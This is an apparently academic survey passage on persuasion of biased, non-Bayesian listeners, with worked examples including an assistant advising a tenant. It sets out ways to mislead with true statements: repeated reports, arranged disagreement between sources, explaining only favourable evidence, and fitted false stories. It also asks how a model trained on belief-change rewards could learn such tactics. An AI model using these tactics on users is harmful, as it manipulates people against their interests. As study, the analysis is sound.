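A judge who heard no evidence would acquit everyone and be right 70 per cent of the time. The over-inferring judge is right less often than that, while the conservative judge is right more often because her caution forces the prosecutor to bring better evidence.

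More caution helps the judge further, up to a point. With w = 0.4, she convicts 37.5 per cent of defendants and is right in 92.5 per cent of cases. With w = 2/7, she convicts only on proof of guilt, so the prosecutor reveals everything and every verdict is correct. If w is any lower, no evidence can convince her, and she is back to acquitting everyone.

This matches De Clippel and Zhang's general condition for when persuasion helps the sender. Persuasion can help him only if there is some finding he would rather show the listener than have her act on her prior. If such a finding exists, he gains, provided that D is continuous, an empty message leaves the listener at her prior, and she is not on the verge of switching actions there. The prosecutor would show proof of guilt to any judge whose w is at least 2/7.

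Under the Grether rule, the likelihood ratio the prosecutor needs is (7/3)^(a/b), so only the ratio of a to b matters. A judge who neglects the base rate, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, also convicts 76 per cent of the time. This case is realistic, and de Clippel and Zhang cite several studies of real judges making mistakes in statistical inference, including base-rate neglect. But a judge who underweights the prior and the evidence by the same factor convicts 60 per cent of the time, like the Bayesian, because the two errors cancel at a threshold of 0.5.

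A more typical judge than any of these, whose beliefs follow the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiments, would convict 57 per cent of defendants, close to the Bayesian rate. If she convicted at a belief of 0.35, so that the prosecutor had to move her only a little, the rate would be 89 per cent, against 86 for a Bayesian. If she required a belief of 0.9, it would be 30.4 per cent, against 33.3. An average listener's bias therefore slightly helps a sender who needs to move her a little and slightly hurts one who needs to move her a lot.

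When there are many possible states, the listener's bias can also change the form of the best scheme. Dominiak and colleagues find that distorting the prior has no qualitative effect on that form. But the sender fully reveals a very different set of states depending on whether the listener's distortion of the evidence curves upward or downward.

### When a recommendation is not enough

A sender facing a Bayesian listener needs no more messages than the listener has actions, because each message can recommend one action. This is a version of the revelation principle. If two messages both lead the tenant to call a plumber, the assistant can merge them into "call a plumber". The tenant's posterior after the merged message lies between the posteriors from the original two, so the tenant will still call.

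A biased listener may not follow the merged advice. Suppose it is equally likely that the bath pipe leaks, the sink pipe leaks, or neither does. The tenant calls a plumber if they put the chance of a leak at 0.75 or more. The assistant names the leaking pipe if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin to pick a pipe. Because it always names a pipe, its message carries no information about whether there is a leak, and a Bayesian tenant still puts the chance of a leak at two-thirds.

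Suppose the tenant has b = 2 and the assistant names the bath pipe. The likelihoods of that message are 1 if the bath pipe leaks, 0 if the sink pipe leaks and 1/2 if neither does. The tenant squares them to get 1, 0 and 1/4. This puts the chance of a leak at 0.8, so the tenant calls a plumber every time. If the assistant had instead said only "call a plumber" in every case, the likelihoods would all have been 1 and the tenant would have done nothing.

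De Clippel and Zhang prove that, with three or more states and a one-to-one D, the revelation principle holds exactly when D maps straight lines to straight lines. The linear rule, the anchored rule and a differing prior all meet this condition, but the Grether rule meets it only if b = 1. With two states, the principle holds if D always rises with x. Even where the principle fails, if a best scheme exists, the sender can achieve the same result with no more messages than there are states.

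### Can biases be ranked?

A sender does best with a listener who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests, and worst with one who never changes her mind. One might hope to rank realistic biases between these extremes.

Under the linear rule, a listener with a higher w can reach every belief that one with a lower w can, and others too. A sender who, like the prosecutor, cares only about what the listener does therefore never does worse with the higher-w listener. This ranking no longer holds once the sender also cares about the truth.

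In de Clippel and Zhang's example, a manager may assign a new venture to Abe, assign it to Bob or drop it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe runs it, he and the manager each gain 1 if it is good and lose 2 if it is bad. Bob would increase both the gains and the losses, so the manager prefers him once she believes the probability that the venture is good exceeds 0.8. Abe designs the preliminary study. With a Bayesian manager, he must keep the correct posterior at or below 0.8 to avoid losing the job to Bob, and his expected payoff is 0.25. A conservative manager with w = 0.9 believes 0.8 when the correct posterior is 0.833. Abe can therefore give her better evidence and still get the job, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

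No two different one-to-one systematic distortions can be ranked by how much they help the sender across all persuasion problems. To prove this, de Clippel and Zhang pick a correct posterior at which the two distortions give different beliefs. They then construct a decision in which the listener takes a particular action only at the belief the first distortion produces there. A listener with the second distortion reaches that belief at some other correct posterior, or never. The sender's payoffs can be set so that the action benefits him at the first posterior and harms him at the other. Swapping the distortions gives an example in which the second is better for the sender.

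Few real decisions depend on a single exact belief. The theorem rules out a universal ranking, but many comparisons still hold within a narrower class, such as senders who want one particular action.

### Wishful listeners

Like Cheng and colleagues, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein (2017) model a motivated listener who updates by the linear rule but chooses w for herself. Since her w never exceeds 1, her belief never moves past the Bayesian answer. With two states and one message, a sender who wants one particular action therefore never gains from this bias. He can gain from it only if, like Abe, he also cares about the truth.

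Wishful thinking, where the listener shifts her belief toward an outcome she would enjoy, can help or hurt the sender. In the model of Augias and Barreto (2020), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, the listener picks the belief that maximises the payoff she looks forward to, minus a mental cost for departing from the correct posterior. The cost is the KL divergence between the two beliefs, divided by a number ρ that measures her wishfulness. The solution is

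belief in a state ∝ correct posterior × exp(ρ × payoff of her chosen action in that state)

She behaves exactly like a Bayesian who values each payoff u at exp(ρu), which makes her less averse to risk. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell whether she is deluded or just more willing to take risks.

When the listener chooses between two actions, the sender gains from the listener's wishful thinking if the action he wants has both the highest possible payoff and the widest gap between its good and bad outcomes. If it has only one of these features, whether he gains depends on how wishful the listener is. A very wishful listener favours the action with the highest possible payoff, while a mildly wishful one favours the action with the widest gap.

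A broker selling a risky fund meets both conditions. Suppose the fund gains 2 or loses 1, and keeping the money in the bank yields 0. A Bayesian buys if the chance of a gain is at least 0.33. A wishful investor with ρ = 1 buys once the correct posterior reaches 0.09. If 5 per cent of such funds are good, the broker's best scheme sells to 15 per cent of Bayesians and 56 per cent of wishful investors.

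Wishful thinking works against a health agency promoting a preventive treatment. Augias and Barreto illustrate this with an illness of severity 2, an infection risk of either 10 or 90 per cent, and a treatment that costs 0.5 and works 80 per cent of the time. A Bayesian takes the treatment once the probability of being in the high-risk group reaches 0.27. A wishful person with ρ = 2 waits until the correct probability reaches 0.69, and when it is 0.5, believes it is only 0.04. If one person in five is at high risk, the best campaign gets 75 per cent of Bayesians to take the treatment, but only 29 per cent of wishful people. Augias and Barreto suggest that this may be why information campaigns often do little to increase preventive care.

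Sometimes wishful thinking changes stated beliefs but not actions. A judge who gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one has no favourite verdict, so she still convicts at a correct posterior of 0.5, and the prosecutor still wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases. But with ρ = 1 she is 73 per cent sure of guilt when she convicts, and her stated belief in guilt averages 0.44 across all cases instead of 0.30. A direction reward for "guilty" would give the prosecutor +0.14 per case, although her verdicts are the same as a Bayesian judge's.

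In another of Augias and Barreto's applications, a politician publicly discloses evidence before a vote. Supporters and opponents of the proposal have different wishes, so they distort the same evidence in opposite directions. The politician's best disclosure scheme is the one that persuades the median voter. If partisan preferences are spread symmetrically around that voter, this scheme also polarises beliefs as much as possible.

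### Anchors and overconfident priors

An anchor on the sender's side of the prior does not always help him. If the listener acts when her belief reaches t, the anchored rule requires a correct posterior of

x = t + (t − anchor) × (1 − w) / w

The correct posterior needed for a conviction is below t only if the judge's anchor is above t. A judge with w = 0.7 and an anchor of 0.45 convicts 58 per cent of the time, less often than a Bayesian, although her anchor is well above the prior of 0.3. With an anchor of 0.9, she needs a correct posterior of only 0.33 and convicts 91 per cent of the time.

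De Clippel and Zhang use the same rule to study advertising. A consumer is unsure how well a product suits her, and the firm decides what to let her find out. Suppose the quality of the match is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and not buying is worth 0.6 to her.

| Consumer | Firm recommends buying if quality is above | Buys | Consumer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 |
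| Anchored at 0.4, w = 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.68 |
| Anchored at 0.8, w = 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.56 |

The Bayesian gets 0.60 with or without the advertising. The consumer with a low opinion of the product gets the best possible result, because the firm has to reserve its recommendation for when the product suits her. If w were one-third or less, she would be too sceptical to buy at all. The consumer who thinks too well of the product ends up worse off than if she had never heard of it.

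A sender who wants one particular action gains when the listener's prior leans too far toward it. If 30 per cent of defendants are guilty but the judge thinks it is 40 per cent, the prosecutor gets 77 per cent of all defendants convicted. If she thinks it is 20 per cent, he gets 48 per cent. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara (2016) first studied differing priors in this setting. De Clippel and Zhang treat them as another systematic distortion, in which the listener's odds are always wrong by the same factor.

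With two states, a sender with a direction reward (a reward for the average change in belief) gains only if the listener underestimates the claim's probability. If the listener's prior is 0.2 and the true probability is 0.3, full disclosure raises her belief by 0.1 on average. If her prior is 0.4, the sender does best to say nothing.

An overconfident prior (a above 1) acts like a prior further from 0.5. With a = 1.5, the judge treats 0.30 as if it were 0.22, and the conviction rate falls to 50 per cent. An overconfident prior helps the sender only if the prior favours his claim. If 70 per cent of defendants were guilty and the judge convicted at a belief of 0.9, the same overconfidence would raise the rate from 78 to 82 per cent. Overconfidence in the evidence (b above 1) helps any sender who needs to raise the listener's belief.

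A listener may also be wrong about how the sender's interests relate to her own. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) considers a client who does not realise that two issues in a consultant's report are connected. This mistake helps the consultant if it makes the client overestimate how often she and the consultant want the same thing. If it makes her underestimate how often they agree, she gains at the consultant's expense.

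### When is the listener worse off than with silence?

The sender can gain without the listener losing. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022), the published version of the theory, also examines when persuasion harms the listener. A simple test is whether her updated belief always falls between her prior and the correct posterior. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) attributes this test to earlier work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin and by Luca Braghieri. If her belief passes the test, information can't leave her worse off on average than no information. If she overshoots the correct posterior, information will leave her worse off on average in some decision, and there is no limit to how much she can lose.

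In Whitmeyer's example, a project earns 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth undertaking if the chance of success is at least 0.6. The chance starts at 0.5, and a hint raises the correct probability to 0.56. A listener who over-reacts to the hint believes the probability is 0.63 and goes ahead, at an expected loss of 1.9.

A listener who under-reacts is safe from that mistake, but more information can still leave her worse off. When w = 0.5, she learns from a coarse report, two times in three, that the chance of success is 0.75. She believes 0.63, goes ahead, and gains 5 on average over all reports. A more detailed report splits the good news into 0.625 and 0.875. She now goes ahead only at 0.875, and her average gain falls to 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, among systematic distortions, only Bayes' rule guarantees that extra detail never hurts and can always be useful in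 some decision.

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, prove the comparison with silence for the linear rule. They are motivated by people's tendency to discount advice from algorithms, as when a merchant takes a marketplace's fraud warning less seriously than it deserves. The result follows from comparing, for each message, the action the listener takes after it with the one she would have taken anyway. The new action's expected advantage over the old one is a straight-line function of her belief. It is zero or negative at her prior, where the old action was best, and zero or positive at her new belief, where she switched. The correct posterior lies further in the same direction from her prior, so the advantage is zero or positive there too.

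A sender who knows about the bias may be better or worse for the listener than one who thinks she is Bayesian. In Pan and colleagues' example, recast for a tenant, the chance of a leak is 0.1 and the tenant has three options:

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Calling a plumber is worth 4 if there is a leak and −1 if there is not. The tenant does this at beliefs between 0.2 and 0.5.
- Ordering a complete refit is worth 54 or −51. The tenant does this from 0.5 upward.

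The firm behind the assistant earns 2 from a call and 10 from a refit. If it thinks the tenant is Bayesian, it aims for a correct posterior of 0.5 to sell the refit. With w = 0.2, the tenant moves only to 0.18, does nothing and gains nothing. A firm that knows w gives up on the refit and provides evidence strong enough to prompt a call, which takes a correct posterior of 0.6. The tenant then gains 0.33 on average, so the firm's knowledge of w helps the tenant.

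When w = 1/3, a firm that does not know w sends evidence meant to sell a refit. This moves the tenant's belief to 0.23, which is enough for the tenant to call a plumber, and the tenant gains 0.30. A firm that knows w can tell that a correct posterior of 0.4 is enough for a call, so it sends weaker evidence more often, and the tenant's gain falls to 0.25. In this case, the firm that did not know w sent more informative messages than it needed to.

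The guarantee against harm holds only if the evidence is genuine and the sender is committed to a scheme that the listener understands. Even a judge with w = 0.7 would raise her belief in guilt to 0.79 and convict if she believed a fabricated proof, and her verdicts could then be right only 30 per cent of the time.

The judge's prior must also be correct. The judge who thinks 40 per cent of defendants are guilty is right in 53 per cent of cases after persuasion, and would have been right in 70 per cent without it. The argument still works if w varies from one message to the next, but it fails if an anchor pulls the judge's beliefs towards it. With an anchor of 0.9 and w = 0.6, an empty message moves her belief from 0.30 to 0.54, and she convicts everyone.

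Finally, the guarantee applies only when the sender sends a single message. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that different sequences of messages can lead to the same correct posterior but different biased beliefs, so the concave closure no longer gives the answer.

### A sender who is unsure of the bias

So far the sender has known the listener's rule exactly. A sender who can only guess the rule has to provide somewhat stronger evidence than the listener seems to require. The extra strength reduces the sender's reward only slightly, whereas evidence that falls just short earns no reward at all.

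De Clippel and Zhang model a prosecutor who knows only that the judge's belief will be within some distance ε of the correct posterior and who plans for the worst case. He aims for a posterior of 0.5 + ε. With ε = 0.05, he can guarantee a conviction rate of 55 per cent, compared with the Bayesian rate of 60. As ε shrinks, the guaranteed rate approaches the Bayesian one, so the theory still approximately holds when the judge makes small mistakes.

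They also allow for a sender who is unsure which rule the receiver uses and assigns probabilities to several. Suppose the prosecutor thinks each of the three judges is equally likely. Evidence designed for the over-inferring judge convinces only her, so its 76 per cent conviction rate applies in a third of cases, or 25 per cent overall. Evidence designed for the Bayesian judge has an overall conviction rate of 40 per cent, and evidence designed for the conservative judge convinces all three and has a rate of 51 per cent. He therefore designs for the conservative judge, and all three judges reach correct verdicts 79 per cent of the time. The over-inferring judge benefits most from his uncertainty, since she was right only 54 per cent of the time when he knew her bias. But if she and the conservative judge were the only possible types, and the probability of facing her were more than about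 two-thirds, he would go back to exploiting her bias.

*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who does not know the listener's prior and judges every scheme by the prior that would be worst for the sender. The sender hedges, and knowing less about the prior can hurt the listener as well as the sender.

*Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot, 2022) assumes only that the listener behaves almost like a Bayesian, without specifying an updating rule. The model has quadratic payoffs and a prior that is the same in every direction. The sender's best message is a linear function of the state when the listener is exactly Bayesian, but it may not be when the listener is almost Bayesian.

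## Can a sender gain from order, repetition and interpretation?

A prosecutor who may speak only once can't win a conviction from a judge who follows the linear rule with w below 2/7, even with proof of guilt. In a conversation he can speak again, but whether that helps him depends on what the judge does with her current belief when the next message arrives.

### Timing and the Bayesian listener

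Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio per message, and the product is the same in any order. Suppose the prosecutor plans a long investigation in which each step depends on what he has found so far. A Bayesian judge would reach the same final belief whether she saw each finding as it came in or the complete record at the end. The investigation is therefore just another signalling scheme, and the limit of 60 convictions per 100 defendants still applies. Repeating a finding adds nothing, because a finding she already knows has a likelihood ratio of 1.

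This argument applies to any payoff that depends on her final belief or action. A reward for each separate move, such as the distance reward, can still depend on timing.

### Repeating proof to a cautious judge

In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das assume that the listener applies her biased rule after every message and carries the result forward as her new prior. A judge with a prior of 0.3 and w = 0.25 then responds to proof of guilt as follows:

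after the first proof: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475

after the second proof: 0.75 × 0.475 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.61

The judge acquits after one proof of guilt and convicts after two. If the prosecutor always learns the truth and presents proof of guilt twice, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and no innocent ones, so repetition helps them both. With two slightly weaker tests, he could also get about two innocent defendants convicted.

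For this result, the second proof has to be a further test that would have cleared an innocent defendant, such as a match from another laboratory. If the prosecutor only read out the first result again, the repeat would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge would stay at 0.475. The result also depends on the timing assumptions. Azrieli and Das describe two alternatives in which the judge stays at 0.475 however many proofs she sees. In one, she processes all the evidence by Bayes' rule and applies her caution once, at the end. In the other, she returns toward her original prior of 0.3 after each message instead of toward her latest belief. They prefer their own assumption, but cite an experiment in which many people's responses to the next message could not be predicted from their latest belief alone.

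A judge who follows the linear rule also never fully rules out guilt, so the prosecutor can try again. The judge with w = 0.7 convicts 51 per cent of defendants after a single investigation. Proof of innocence leaves her belief in guilt at 0.09. The prosecutor can then order a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 4.7 per cent of innocent ones. An incriminating result raises her belief to 0.5, which is enough for her to convict, and her overall conviction rate rises to 53.5 per cent. Everyone she convicts in this second round is innocent, and the prosecutor knows it, although he has reported every test truthfully. Azrieli and Das prove that extra rounds help the sender whenever a listener who follows the linear rule has two options and the sender always wants the one she would not choose unprompted.

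However long the prosecutor goes on, he can't get the judge to convict more than 72 per cent of defendants. When a defendant is innocent, evidence lowers a Bayesian's belief in guilt on average, and the same holds for someone who moves only part of the way. Across innocent defendants, the judge's average belief in guilt therefore can't exceed 0.3, so she can reach the 0.5 she needs to convict for at most 60 per cent of them. Even if she convicts all the guilty, her conviction rate is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

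Extra rounds also produce drift under the linear rule, although a single message can't. Suppose a tenant with w = 0.5 starts with a belief of 0.5 that the pipe leaks, and the assistant can prove whether it does. If the pipe doesn't leak, the assistant proves this once, and the tenant's belief falls to 0.25. If the pipe leaks, the assistant proves it twice, and the belief rises to 0.875. The average belief is then 0.56, so a direction reward for "the pipe leaks" averages +0.06. With unlimited proofs of a leak, the average reward approaches +0.125.

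Azrieli and Das found a strategy that earns nearly +0.14. The assistant first runs a test that catches every leak but gives a false alarm for 41.5 per cent of sound pipes. Only after an alarm does it prove whether the pipe leaks. When the alarm is false, the tenant's belief in a leak falls from a higher level and stops at 0.30 instead of 0.25. Rewarding the overall change in belief, as Liu and colleagues do, does not remove these gains, because the repetition changes the tenant's final belief.

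The order of the messages matters less. Suppose this tenant hears two contradictory reports, each 75 per cent reliable. Their belief in a leak ends at 0.509 if the report of a leak comes last and at 0.491 if it comes first, while a Bayesian's would return to 0.5.

### When delay is neutral, and when silence persuades

With some biased listeners, the sender has no reason to care about timing. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that these are essentially the listeners whose updating is divisible, meaning that they reach the same belief whether they process two messages together or one after the other. The proof assumes some regularity conditions and that the listener's belief after conclusive evidence does not depend on her prior.

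The Grether rule is divisible when a = 1, whatever the value of b. For example, someone who squares every likelihood ratio reaches the same posterior odds whether the evidence arrives in one step or two. Over-reaction and under-reaction to evidence therefore give the sender no reason to delay.

A sender can gain from repetition when the receiver neglects her prior. A judge with a = 0.5 takes the square root of her prior odds each time a message arrives, even an empty one such as "we are still looking into this". One empty message moves her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.40, and a second moves it to 0.45. The prosecutor's best single investigation convicts 76 per cent of defendants when b = 1. If he sends one empty message first, the rate is 87 per cent, and if he sends two, it is 93 per cent. With enough empty messages, he can get almost everyone convicted.

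Delay instead hurts the prosecutor when the judge has an overconfident prior. With a = 1.5, an empty message lowers her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.22, and the conviction rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent. A prosecutor who controls the timing can avoid this loss by presenting his evidence first, because it moves her belief to 0 or 0.5, and later empty messages don't change either value.

Kobayashi considers the near-certain conviction unnatural and suggests limiting the number of rounds or using a different rule. The size of the effect also depends heavily on a. In the second card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, a was about 0.98. At that value and b = 1, ten empty messages would raise the conviction rate only from 60.5 to 65.5 per cent. It is also unclear whether people neglect their prior again with every message.

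Anchoring has a similar effect if the anchor acts on every message. The belief of the tenant with the plumber's leaflet rises from 0.50 to 0.58 after one empty message and to 0.64 after two, and eventually comes close to 0.9, even if the assistant never says anything false.

### One report heard three times

Suppose a leak detector that is right 60 per cent of the time indicates a leak. The assistant mentions the reading in one answer, paraphrases it in the next, and then links to a web page that relies on it. The reading justifies raising the probability of a leak from 0.50 to 0.60. A tenant who takes the three mentions for independent readings multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and reaches 0.77.

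Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and several experiments have found it. The tenant responds to the repeated reading exactly as the tenant with b = 3 responded to a single reading. The size reward is therefore just as inflated and the tenant just as badly informed, even though every statement the assistant made was true.

In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) work out how much a sender can gain from this. Their listener knows how reliable each report is and updates correctly on a single report, but treats all reports as independent given the truth. If the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, he only needs to send copies of one report. Their combined likelihood ratio must be 7/3 to raise the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, so the more copies he sends, the weaker each can be.

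| Copies of the report | Likelihood ratio of each | Innocent defendants it incriminates | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 92% | 94% |

As the number of copies grows, the conviction rate approaches 100 per cent. The 72 per cent limit does not apply to this judge, because she misunderstands how the messages relate to one another.

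The main theorem shows that, with enough reports, the sender can choose a belief for the listener in each state of the world and produce that belief with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. For example, he could make the listener believe the opposite of the truth most of the time.

Repeating one report can't mislead a receiver more often than not, because any informative report favours the truth more than half the time. The sender has to arrange for the reports to disagree. Suppose a tenant who thinks a leak is 50 per cent likely consults three detectors, each right two-thirds of the time, and treats them as independent. When there is a leak, the sender arranges for all three to indicate it half the time and for exactly one to indicate it the other half. Each detector is still right two-thirds of the time, but whenever two deny the leak, the tenant's belief in it falls to one-third.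 The sender does the reverse when there is no leak, and so misleads the tenant half the time, compared with a third of the time with one detector. With ten detectors that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the sender can mislead the tenant two-thirds of the time.

A tenant who knew the pattern would never be wrong, since an odd number of detectors indicate a leak only when there is one. Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender commits in advance to how all the reports vary together, the listener sees no connection between them, and the number of reports is unlimited. Their model does not cover a listener who suspects that the reports are partly connected. Also, anyone can repeat a report, but a sender must control many sources to arrange disagreement between them.

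In a related model of election campaigns, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021, *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*) find that campaigners do best by spreading good news from different sources over time, and sometimes by releasing all the bad news together.

Overlooking a connection between facts, rather than between messages, can protect the listener, as it protected the client who underestimated how often she and her consultant agreed. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, describe a company that cares only about whether a project is profitable and a consultant who cares only about whether it is sustainable. Thirty per cent of projects are profitable and 35 per cent are sustainable, and the two go together more often than they would by chance. A company that knows this makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, the same as without the consultant.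 A company that thinks the two are unrelated is harder to convince that a sustainable project is profitable. The consultant therefore has to recommend more of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable, and the company makes the right decision 76 per cent of the time.

### Supplying the story

A sender can also offer an interpretation of the evidence without changing the evidence itself. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) assume that people can't come up with such interpretations themselves but can judge them. The listener compares the sender's interpretation with the one she already had, adopts whichever makes the known facts more probable, and then applies Bayes' rule correctly within it.

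In their opening example, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes, and an investor wants to know how likely the next venture is to succeed. The investor initially thinks all success rates are equally likely. In truth, one rate governs all five ventures, which makes the estimate 4/7, or 57 per cent. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three ventures count, which raises the estimate to 4/5, or 80 per cent.

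The investor then checks which story fits the record better. Under a single success rate, the chance of that exact record is 1 in 60. If the rate changed after the second venture, the chance is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 1 in 12. The false story makes the record five times as probable, so the investor adopts it. A longer record would help the persuader because there would be more points at which to claim that the rate changed.

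But a story that fits well tends to make the facts unsurprising, and unsurprising facts don't justify a large change of belief. Write F for the probability of the observed facts under the listener's existing story. A new story must make them at least as probable, and it can't give them a probability above 1 when the claim is true. By Bayes' rule,

highest belief the sender can produce = prior / F

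In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an investor thinks one fund in five is good, and sees a fund with high returns last year. The investor thinks 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones have such a year, so F is 0.35, and the investor alone would put the chance that this fund is good at 43 per cent. A broker can raise that to 57 per cent (0.2 / 0.35). A broker who said that high returns prove a fund is good would fail, because that would mean only 20 per cent of funds have high returns. The claim therefore explains the high returns less well than the investor's own view, which puts the figure at 35 per cent.

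The limit is looser than it looks, because the sender can choose an explanation after seeing the facts. In the meter example, the tenant starts with a belief of 0.2 that there is a leak. If the meter turned overnight (F = 0.32), the assistant can say that a leak always turns it and other causes rarely do, which raises the tenant's belief to 0.63 instead of 0.50. If the meter stood still (F = 0.68), the assistant can say that leaks of this kind never register at night, which raises the belief to 0.29 instead of lowering it to 0.06. The tenant hears only one of these explanations, so does not notice that they contradict each other. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the tenant's belief averages 0.40. A direction reward would therefore average +0.20, even though the assistant reported every reading correctly.

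Unlike repetition, this method usually requires a false claim. Here, the assistant has to misstate how leaks affect meters. A fact-checker who compared the answer with the meter would still find no error, because the false claim concerns how the reading came about. The listener's mistake is to judge a story only by how well it fits the facts, without asking how many other stories the sender could have told.

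Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a very naive listener. She does not discount a story because the person telling it is biased, and she has no prior view about which stories are plausible. They report that their main results still hold in a weaker form if she demands a better fit from biased senders or averages over the stories she hears. It also matters which stories she is willing to consider, since the tenant might refuse to believe that leaks don't register at night.

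Competition between persuaders does not reliably lead listeners to the truth. When the facts are partly due to chance, the true story fits them poorly, and a rival can beat it with one that explains every detail. Rivals therefore push each other toward stories that fit too well. These stories make the facts unsurprising and leave the listener near her prior. A persuader who wants her to hold the right belief may do better with a false story that leads to it. The same difficulty could arise in market making, where the rebuttal "this was mostly luck" would have to compete with a neater explanation.

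### Explaining only the good news

A sender can mislead through interpretation without saying anything false. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) models a message with several parts, none of which the listener can understand until someone explains it. The sender chooses which parts to explain, and every explanation gives accurate statistics.

Suppose the evidence against each defendant consists of two chemical markers. Both match if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor arranges the tests so that exactly one matches, chosen at random. He then explains only one matching marker to the judge, truthfully saying that it matches in every guilty case and in half of innocent ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A judge whose prior is one-third or more convicts every time. If she had known what both markers meant, she would have seen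 that a mixed result proves innocence.

With K parts, the highest possible conviction rate is

prior × (1 + S), up to a maximum of 100 per cent

S is the number of ways to choose half of the K markers, with half rounded down. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the conviction rate is 60 per cent with one marker, 90 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three. With ten markers, S is 252, and the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted even if only one in 250 were guilty.

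Eliaz and colleagues acknowledge that a sender is unlikely to have accurate statistics ready for every combination of ten parts. If he can explain only one part at a time, S becomes K, and he needs a prior of 1/11. The trick also loses its value if enough judges understand the whole message. With two markers, a sender does no better than in the standard Bayesian case once half the judges know what both mean.

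The judge errs by drawing no conclusion from what the prosecutor left unexplained. She applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she understands, and so does the tenant who trusts an assistant that reports one night in seven. A chatbot would exploit the same error if it summarised a long medical report and explained only the reassuring values.

### Framing

The last method is framing, which *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines as wording that the sender chooses before learning the facts and that changes the listener's prior belief, as a slogan does for a brand. The listener then updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule, as a listener with a wrong prior would, except that the sender has some control over how wrong the prior is.

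If the evidence is fixed, a small shift in a judge's prior can be enough to change her verdicts. Suppose an investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The printed example swaps guilty and innocent.) If the judge's prior is 0.33, an incriminating result raises her belief in guilt to 0.496, and she acquits everyone. If a turn of phrase first raises her prior to one-third, the same result raises her belief to 0.5, and she convicts about 66 per cent of defendants. When the prosecutor can also redesign the investigation, his gain increases gradually with the prior. Moving the prior from 0.30 to one-third then raises the highest conviction rate he can achieve from 60 to 65 per cent.

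Dütting and colleagues prove that this difference is general. When the evidence is fixed, the sender's payoff usually jumps as the listener's prior changes. Finding a nearly optimal prior to aim for is also NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for large problems. When the sender chooses the framing and the evidence together, the payoff changes smoothly, so a sender who slightly mispredicts a phrase's effect loses only a little of the payoff.

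They then automated the search. One language model wrote advertising copy for a fictional clothing brand, and another estimated what a target customer would believe after reading it. Discounts served as the evidence, and a program calculated the best pattern of discounts for those beliefs. A third model scored the copy for soundness, to catch invented claims. The writing model received the seller's payoff multiplied by the soundness score, then tried again. Starting from the text that the outdoor brand Patagonia uses for its jackets, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found copy that scored higher.

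The copy need not contain anything false, and much of it may be too vague to be true or false. But the soundness score penalizes invention and does not prevent it, so a large enough gain in payoff could outweigh a small loss of soundness.

There is little evidence that the copy would work on people. Dütting and colleagues asked 55 people to compare pairs of product descriptions after reading the original Patagonia text, and used the answers to estimate the beliefs the text produced. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these, and Claude's put the products in the same order. But the participants judged what a described type of customer would think, and the comparison covered only the original text. The new copy's improved scores come entirely from a model's predictions of what customers would believe.

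## Would a system trained on belief change find the biases?

In most of the economists' models, the sender knows the listener's updating rule from the start. A language model in training on a belief-change reward has no such information, but it could still come to exploit a bias in three ways:

- Planning: the system has a model of how the listener updates, and works out which message will earn the most.
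- Probing: the system sends messages partly to see how the listener reacts, and infers the bias from the reactions.
- Reinforcement: training makes any message that earned a high reward more common. Neither the system nor the designer has to know that the listener has a bias.

Planning is limited by the accuracy of the system's model of the listener. Probing needs repeated contact with the same listener, or with similar ones, and a record of how they responded. Reinforcement works only if the bias is systematic, so that its effects don't cancel out over many listeners, and if the listeners used in training have it. It also requires that the system sometimes produces a message that triggers the bias, and that nothing else in the reward penalises that message.

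### Planning with a model of the listener

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested whether a model fitted to people's choices leads to a different signalling scheme. They recruited 400 online workers for a guessing game with two urns, X and Y. About half knew that the computer would pick X 40 per cent of the time, and the rest knew that it would pick X 20 per cent of the time. Each worker knew the mix of red and blue balls in both urns, saw one ball from the chosen urn, and earned three cents for naming the right urn. Tang and Ho chose the mixes so that the correct probability of X after a red ball ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in both groups.

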